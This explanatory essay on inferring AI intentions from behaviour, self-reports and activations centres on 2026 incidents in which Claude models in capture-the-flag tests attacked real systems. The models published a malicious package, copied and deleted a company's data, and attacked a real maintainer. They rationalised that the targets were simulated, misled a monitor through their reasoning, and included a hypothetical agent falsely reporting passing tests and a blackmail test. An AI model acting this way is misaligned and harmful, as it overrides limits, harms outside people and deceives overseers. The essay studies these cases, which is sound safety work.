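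To find evidence of intent, researchers would need to compare cases where a model makes the same false statement with different aims, such as fooling a reader and writing a convincing villain. They would need to identify the aim without relying on the probe, perhaps by changing what the model has read about its reader and checking whether it still makes the statement. If the probe's output changed with the aim, the probe would be tracking something much closer to an intention to deceive.

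A probe that responds to something merely correlated with lying would still help an overseer decide which of an agent's reports to check. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors could plausibly do this, but they consider a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95 per cent probability" well out of reach.

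## What did activation readings show when Claude models attacked real systems during tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

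All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. After failing to find the flag on its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with a nearly identical name, copied its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, and the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system while looking for it.

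Nobody disputes these events. The disagreement has been over what the models were doing, and Anthropic gave two different answers within six weeks.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The main evidence was Mythos 5's chain of thought, where it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic also pointed out that these exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

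At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic said it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, tending to keep working on the task even when this could lead to harm.

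A chain of thought can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1 per cent when it could read the reasoning, which made the targets look simulated.

For the September assessment, researchers reread the transcripts, questioned the models at various points in copies of the transcripts, resampled from edited versions and examined activations. Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

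### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881. At action 81, it wrote that a check on new accounts "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded with fair confidence that it was in a simulation, and it never seriously reconsidered.

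To find out whether the model could have recognised the evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, for about 1 per cent of its actions. For 72 per cent, it described the output as part of the simulation, and for 27 per cent it did not address whether the system was real.

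Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79 and 1 exaggerates the bias. The separate instances had not read that there was no internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each output looked real. A model that has read that it has no internet access can reasonably assume at first that a convincing output is simulated.

The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse, because it acknowledged possible effects on real systems less often even as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged that its actions might have such effects. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came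 as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent, against 13 per cent otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty that there was none 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited what it was doing 7 per cent of the time.

The researchers edited the transcript at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, making the internet look more obviously real, and resampled from there. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. In a further test, they added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent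 of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Whether its targets were real seems to have affected Mythos 5's choice only once it was nearly certain. An indifferent model would have ignored that line too, and a model that cared in the ordinary way would have become more cautious once it thought the targets might be real.

Part of the explanation may be that the model tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three of its own turns came in between. That drop seems to fit such a tendency better than a considered decision to accept a risk.

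### What did the activations add?

Researchers obtained all these results from text. They turned to activations to find out whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down, and used two tools. One was the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. The other was the template lens, or T-lens, which compares an activation with the model's typical state just before a particular word:

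template for word w = average activation just before w in a large body of text

T-lens score for w = how closely activation h resembles the template for w

A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state resembles the one that usually comes before "perhaps", whether or not the model then writes it. The T-lens doesn't write sentences, so it can't invent details as an NLA can, but it gives only a score for each word.

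Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, without hedging. Words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", scored higher than usual at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. This could be a sign of unspoken doubt, but the difference is only three or four tokens in every hundred. It could also mean that "this is probably a simulated service" was a natural alternative to the sentence the model wrote, in which case the difference would reflect phrasing more than belief.

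The NLA results look more striking. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19 per cent) the NLA descriptions referred to something as real when the surrounding text did not. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded.

However, "real" might describe a payment page that works rather than showing an error message, and a good simulation would contain working pages too. To argue that its surroundings are simulated, a model also has to represent the possibility that they are real, if only to reject it. Anthropic gives no comparison figure from an exercise that was actually simulated. If the NLA's output also included "real" for 19 per cent of the actions in such an exercise, the 44 cases would not be evidence of doubt.

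The third result concerns Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. The researchers took 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, and generated NLA descriptions of each one five times. They counted an answer as showing rationalisation if at least ten tokens carried a sign of it in at least three of the five attempts. 103 answers, or 4 per cent, met this standard. One description described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

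Anthropic offers a benign reading of this. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it would probably have continued the attack if the researchers had let it run. An argument can be a justification even if the model doesn't believe it, so the description may summarise the text and what was likely to come next without revealing a motive.

The researchers tried to rule out something similar for the internal research model. They found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where it acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the sign would also be missing under the benign reading. A better comparison would be with answers from a genuine simulation, where the same argument would be sound. If "building a justification" appeared less often there, the NLA would be detecting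 something beyond the wording.

Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, because NLAs can make things up and single-word scores are difficult to interpret. It still considers them weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, since they are consistent with what the model's contradictory answers suggest. The agreement between the two tools is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between independent tools would be, because both read activations from text about whether things were real.

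### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was on the real internet. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users. When the researchers questioned it, it said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real. It said in 75 per cent that it had authorisation, and in the rest it was unsure. It assumed that the company was in scope because the site was reachable from the exercise and the name matched. When asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

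Resampling supports this account of its mistake. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of reruns from the unedited transcript. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the rate (67 per cent). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than changing anything. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's actions therefore depended on whether it had permission rather than whether the company was real. Anthropic reached this conclusion without reporting any activation readings for Opus 4.7.

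The research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model labelled 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate instance that saw them one at a time labelled 66 per cent that way. Much later, the research model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had treated its decision to stop as an encouraging sign that newer models might behave better.

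The model stopped partly by luck. When the researchers resampled from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If each further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be about even (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If instead the model had become fixed on continuing in most runs, those runs might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

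Whether the model stopped still depended on the evidence that the situation was real. It stopped in none of the reruns when a fictional company name replaced the real one, and in all of them when its own reasoning included a statement that the situation was real. The model was also willing to give up when the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, and did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

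NLA readings of the research model's activations consistently showed signs of rationalisation when the model kept constructing reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in its reasoning, the researchers found no evidence of a hidden belief that the environment was real. The NLAs may have found little else because the model had already written down most of its doubts.

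Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely. An early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the harness did not carry out the command. The model tried to abandon it seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outside system. Whenever it was asked about its targets, it said that they were part of the exercise or that the exercise authorised them.

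### What did outside investigators find?

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project that a real person maintained.

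In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that moment with simulated tools. When a transcript grows too long, the model receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, when asked about the attack, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the model resumed the task instead of being questioned, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

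This seems to conflict with the test where a single line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The two tests differ in several ways, including the target and the length of the reruns. The line also appeared in the latest tool output, whereas the summary came before a new series of up to 50 turns. That difference fits the earlier finding about reminders.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is completing the task, but say this is difficult to analyse.

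A model can make errors in one direction without a motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would produce the same invalid arguments, but it would not so easily explain why Mythos 5 admitted possible harm twice as often in a private note.

Anthropic has also given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. In late November 2026, METR's list of updates included no report on either set of incidents. METR had published a proposal for such investigations in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted them to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

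### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence?

Anthropic uses the words "knowingly", "reckless" and "negligent" in roughly their everyday senses. Criminal law has more exact ones. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, distinguishes four grades of fault. Applied to harm, they are roughly:

- Purpose: the person is trying to cause the harm.
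- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of causing it, but isn't trying to.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it, and takes that risk.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk, but ought to be aware of it.

The last two also require conduct that falls far below a reasonable standard. The code was written for people, and using its categories here doesn't imply that a model is legally responsible for anything. The categories are useful because each requires a different state of mind, which takes different evidence to establish.

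There is little sign that any of the models aimed to harm a company. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was unaware that the security company existed when it published the package. Once it had learned that the host was real, it searched for a simulated place to publish, which also suggests that its goal was to get the flag, not to cause damage.

Knowledge is harder to rule out. It would be the right grade if Mythos 5 had been practically certain that it was on the real internet while writing that everything was simulated. The code also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes otherwise. But when the researchers asked for a number at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2. Those figures may not be sincere, and the activation readings are too weak to give a better estimate.

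Whether the model was reckless or negligent depends on what it was aware of and when. At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, so it had at least considered the risk. Even a 5 per cent chance of attacking a real organisation is hard to justify for the sake of a test. Anthropic writes that the model "knowingly took actions that might be harmful", which describes recklessness in the code's sense, because the model knew of a risk. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged any risk in its answers. If those answers were sincere, negligence fits the publication better, although the model had become unaware of the risk by dismissing the evidence. If it still had doubts but didn't write them down, the publication was reckless too.

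Opus 4.7 would get different grades of culpability for different facts. It knew that the company was real. It seems to have rarely considered whether it had permission, since the question came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, and that is closer to negligence. But when the researchers asked it to estimate the probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it answered 25 per cent. If it was already aware of that possibility when it attacked, it was reckless, but it may equally have first thought of the possibility when the researchers asked.

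The same division appears in the UK institute's reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about possible harm in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model either did not consider harm or considered it without writing that down, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

### Which evidence could settle each description?

People have described these incidents in at least four ways. Several of the descriptions can be true of the same run, and testing them requires different kinds of evidence.

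| Description | What has to be true | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an exercise | The model was trying to get the flag | Its instructions, its reasoning, and reruns that change what would help it get the flag |
| Attacking a company | The system belonged to a real company | Network records and the company's own logs |
| Acting without authority | Nobody entitled to permit the attack had done so | Agreements, access rules and the terms of the exercise |
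| Acting recklessly | The model was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason | For awareness, its reasoning, answers, reruns and activations; for the rest, a standard of reasonable conduct |

Whether a model attacked a company or acted without authority depends on facts outside the model, just as whether it sent the email did in the mock server example. Anthropic established that the targets were real by investigating the systems involved, and no reading of the model could have replaced that investigation.

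Anscombe held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Opus 4.7 meant to break into the company's site and knew the site was real, so its act was intentional under the description "attacking a real company". It seems not to have meant to act without authority, because it mostly stopped when it read that it had none. Mythos 5 was also attacking a real company by the time it entered the security company's database, but whether it did so intentionally depends on whether it believed its own account of a simulation.

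The first description is the best supported, because the models kept returning to the flag for between 10 and 34 hours. But it doesn't settle what counted as part of the exercise. None of the instructions said which systems were in scope, and Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended publishing a package to be a solution. Only the designers could say, and their answer would affect whether Mythos 5 was solving the exercise as set or had gone outside it.

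## Should we describe a model's actions from its behaviour, its self-reports or its internal states?

Anthropic's investigators trusted text more than activations because they had more experience interpreting text. Philosophers disagree about whether text would still deserve more trust if the tools for reading activations were much better.

### Starting from behaviour

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and take them literally. They argue that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention, so ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They think it is a mistake to start from low-level facts about how the program works, or from a ready-made theory of the mind.

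According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever also hold that findings about mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does but isn't directly part of its neural circuitry. Recordings of neurons would never reveal the module, yet nobody could explain the brain's behaviour without it. The example is less convincing for language models, because anything that affects a model's output must act through its weights and activations. The module might be a pattern in the way many circuits work together, but then a researcher who knew what to look for could find it.

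The step from action to intention also doesn't establish which intention a model has. It implies that a model that always gives Alice wrong answers has some intention, but that intention may or may not be to deceive her.

Friedman and Duede make a more modest case for starting from behaviour. They argue that internal readings often fit several mental states equally well. For example, a lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Both belief and acceptance guide what people do, so a probe showing that a model treats a statement as true doesn't show whether the model believes the statement or only accepts it. In people, we distinguish the two by looking at how they behave in different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Suppose an agent reports that a backup succeeded.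 If it becomes less sure on learning that someone is about to wipe the original disk, it may only have accepted that the backup was good.

Friedman and Duede take their approach from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One of the paper's examples is a fish that finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had studied its brain by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. They learned what to look for from the fish's behaviour, but still had to look inside the fish to find it. Friedman and Duede accept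 this, and object only to treating mechanisms as the main part of the explanation.

Daniel Dennett, whose account of belief Smith and colleagues used in their work on deception, described beliefs and aims as real patterns in behaviour. On that account, a chess program can want to protect its queen even if no single part of the program corresponds to that want.

### A machine that looks up its answers

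The standard objection to relying on behaviour alone is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981 and that *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) retells. Programmers give a machine a table of every sensible conversation up to some length. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and produces the next line. It could talk about anything as well as a person does, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own.

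Nobody could build this machine. Even if each line had only 1,000 sensible replies, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations of 20 lines. A defender of behaviour can therefore say that any real system that converses so flexibly must be working out its replies. That is a good answer in practice, but it concedes to Block that how a system produces its replies matters, because it treats flexible behaviour as evidence of that process.

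Grzankowski gives a real example of a model whose process is simpler than its output suggests. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, correctly adds "Mary" to the end of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. A competent speaker might rely on knowing that people don't usually give things to themselves. Researchers found that the model instead uses a circuit that finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one left over.

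Behavioural tests could also expose this shortcut. If the sentence also said that Mary had waited outside, both names would appear twice and the rule would leave no name to choose. But few people would think of that test without knowing the rule. Behavioural tests were enough, however, to explain Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic a century ago. Investigators varied who asked the questions and found that Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading people's unconscious cues.

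Grzankowski also describes two models that reject every Hispanic mortgage applicant. One represents ethnicity and uses it to decide, while the other responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic. A bank should withdraw both, but Grzankowski thinks only the first is implementing bigotry. The bank could not tell the models apart from its records. It could do so by testing them on invented applicants who had one property without the other, but it would need to know which property to vary, and inspecting the models is a good way to find out.

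### A log of the model's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, would like to use a model's internal states to keep a "thought log" of what it believes, wants and supposes over time. This is more ambitious than most current methods, which identify concepts. If we know only that "kill" and "humans" are active, we can't tell whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole statement, we would still need to know whether the model believes it, wants it or is merely supposing it. In a simple example, the log records that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it.

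The log Chalmers proposes could draw on a model's activations, weights, inputs, outputs and history, and on relevant facts about its environment. He compares his proposal with two projects from the 1970s. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers follows Lewis, but uses computational facts instead of physical ones.

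Many theories of what internal states represent rely on both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Behaviour is relevant to how a state is used, because a researcher has to know what the state would lead the model to do in order to write "goal" in the log rather than "judgement". The complaint about belief and acceptance therefore applies more to today's tools than to the idea of a log.

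Those tools still need a lot of work. Researchers have edited GPT-J so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". It is hard to say what belief, if any, a log should record for this model. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

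### Would the model still mislead if it already had approval?

Some computer scientists define intention by what an agent would do if things were different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who will inherit money if his cousin Rufus dies. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He wouldn't have planted it if it wouldn't affect whether Rufus died, but he would still have planted it if it wouldn't affect whether Sibella died. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

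This simple test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the test would imply that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, once settled, would leave Louis with no reason to prefer planting the bomb.

The outcomes we count as intended can depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if we compare the job with not working, but only intends to impress his girlfriend if we compare it with another job at the same pay.

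Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it once that action was sure to bring about the same outcome:

value of what the agent did ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome assured

Suppose two tests still fail after an agent repairs a program, but it tells the user that all the tests pass. The agent values approval at 10 and lying at −2. Lying is certain to win approval, so its value is 10 − 2 = 8. Telling the truth would win approval 30 per cent of the time, so its value is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The table shows the value of telling the truth if various outcomes were certain anyway.

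| What would happen even if the agent told the truth | Value of the truth | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | 10 | Yes |
| The user believes the tests pass, perhaps because of a faulty display, and so approves | 10 | Yes, as a means to approval |
| The user releases the faulty program | 3 | No, it is a side effect |

The second row matters most for deception. The agent said something false and intended the user to believe it, because that belief was how it would get approval. A model that says "all tests pass" out of habit would say it regardless of what the user already believed.

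Nobody knows how much a real model values approval, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. Researchers bring about the outcome in advance and see whether the agent acts differently. One agent learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of it, the agent ignored it and continued to the end, so getting the coin had not been its aim.

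Researchers could tell the agent with the failing tests, in a message, that the user has already approved the work and can't withdraw approval. If the agent lied in 80 of 100 runs without this message and in 10 of 100 with it, that would be good evidence that it usually lied to win approval. If it still lied in 80 with the message, approval was probably not the main reason, unless the agent had overlooked or disbelieved the message.

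Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree for an ideal agent, one that always does what best serves its goals however its situation changes, and switches to a different action only if it gains by doing so. Language models are less consistent. Mythos 5, for example, was much less likely to obey a reminder after a few more turns.

The added message can also change more than researchers mean it to. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. It seems far more likely that the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about than that GPT-4 had first translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives, which is what the test implies at face value. Similarly, a message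 about approval might make an agent more honest by making it suspect it is being tested. Researchers could check this with a message that mentions approval but leaves it undecided.

### What could activations add to the test?

Activations could help to explain a run in which the agent lies even though it has approval. The agent may not care about approval, or it may not have registered that approval was given, and it would behave the same way in both cases. Researchers could train a probe on other tasks to detect whether a model is treating a decision as settled. If the probe showed that the agent still treated approval as undecided, the run would be weak evidence about its aims. The maze study similarly compared a model's moves with the model's own inaccurate map.

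Researchers could also change the agent's internal state and leave the prompt alone, which would avoid the problem with the C-4 message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, shows how this might work. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

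word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final activations, and W converts final activations into a score for each word. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts so that J would reflect what the model is generally ready to generate text about, rather than what a single prompt calls for.

Researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers then suppressed the directions for these and similar words, leaving the prompt unchanged. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In effect, they were checking whether the model would still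 refrain if it had not recognised the test, and it usually did, but not always.

Researchers could suppress an agent's representation of undecided approval in the same way and see whether the agent stopped lying. For comparison, they would also need to suppress its representations of unrelated words, since any damage to a model's activations might change what it does.

Finding "approval" in the activations during a lie would prove much less, since the agent might represent approval only because the user had mentioned it. To show that approval was its reason for lying, there would have to be a change in the agent's behaviour. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to appeal to the biases of the systems that graded it, but that was informative because they already knew what the training had encouraged.

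### What does a model know when it describes itself?

The agent's own explanation of why it lied could be plausible but false, so asking it, though simpler, isn't enough. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. To check self-reports, researchers need to know what state the model is in, and one way is to put it in that state themselves.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a thought into its activations, and added the vector while asking whether it noticed one.

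At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. However, when the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed.

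Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some of the effect, though not all, may arise because the injection makes the text seem unusual to the model, so part of what looks like noticing an internal state could be noticing odd text. The same paper cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's output probabilities can reflect an injection even when the model writes that there was none, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

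A model can notice a thought about bread without knowing what it is doing, since it could represent bread while recommending it, warning against it or trying not to mention it. The inserted-word experiment comes closer to testing for that knowledge, because researchers ask the model whether it meant to say something. But when they had planted the concept beforehand, Claude accepted the word as its own and invented a reason why it had come to mind. This resembles someone interpreting evidence about their own past behaviour.

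The workspace paper helps explain which states a model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. They also built a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Claude's reports therefore seem to depend on a small part of its activity.

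The model can do some things without using that part. When the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar test, a swap changed Claude's count of the characters in a line from 46 to 65, but didn't change where it broke the line when continuing the text.

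So a model's report can depend on one state while its writing depends on another. But the experiment doesn't show Claude misdescribing its own writing, because the questions were about a passage it had been given and the continuation came from a separate run. A more direct test would make the swap, have Claude announce which language it was going to write in, and check which language it used. A writer with what Anscombe calls practical knowledge who had announced French and found herself writing Spanish would correct the writing, as Anscombe's shopper corrects what is in his basket.

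Some evidence suggests that what a model would say about its conduct can influence that conduct. In one study, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted. Suppressing the model's internal directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" largely removed the improvement. The states the model would have used to describe its principles therefore helped to guide its behaviour, more as a shopping list guides a shopper than as a detective's list records what the shopper buys.

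If the agent with the failing tests says that it lied to win approval, researchers could look for the internal state behind that answer and change that state. If the agent then gave a different explanation and also stopped lying, its original answer would be much more credible. But the workspace paper warns that a model may have practised some kinds of misbehaviour so thoroughly that they no longer depend on the states it can report. If the agent's lying were like this, it might sincerely give the wrong reason for it, or no reason at all.
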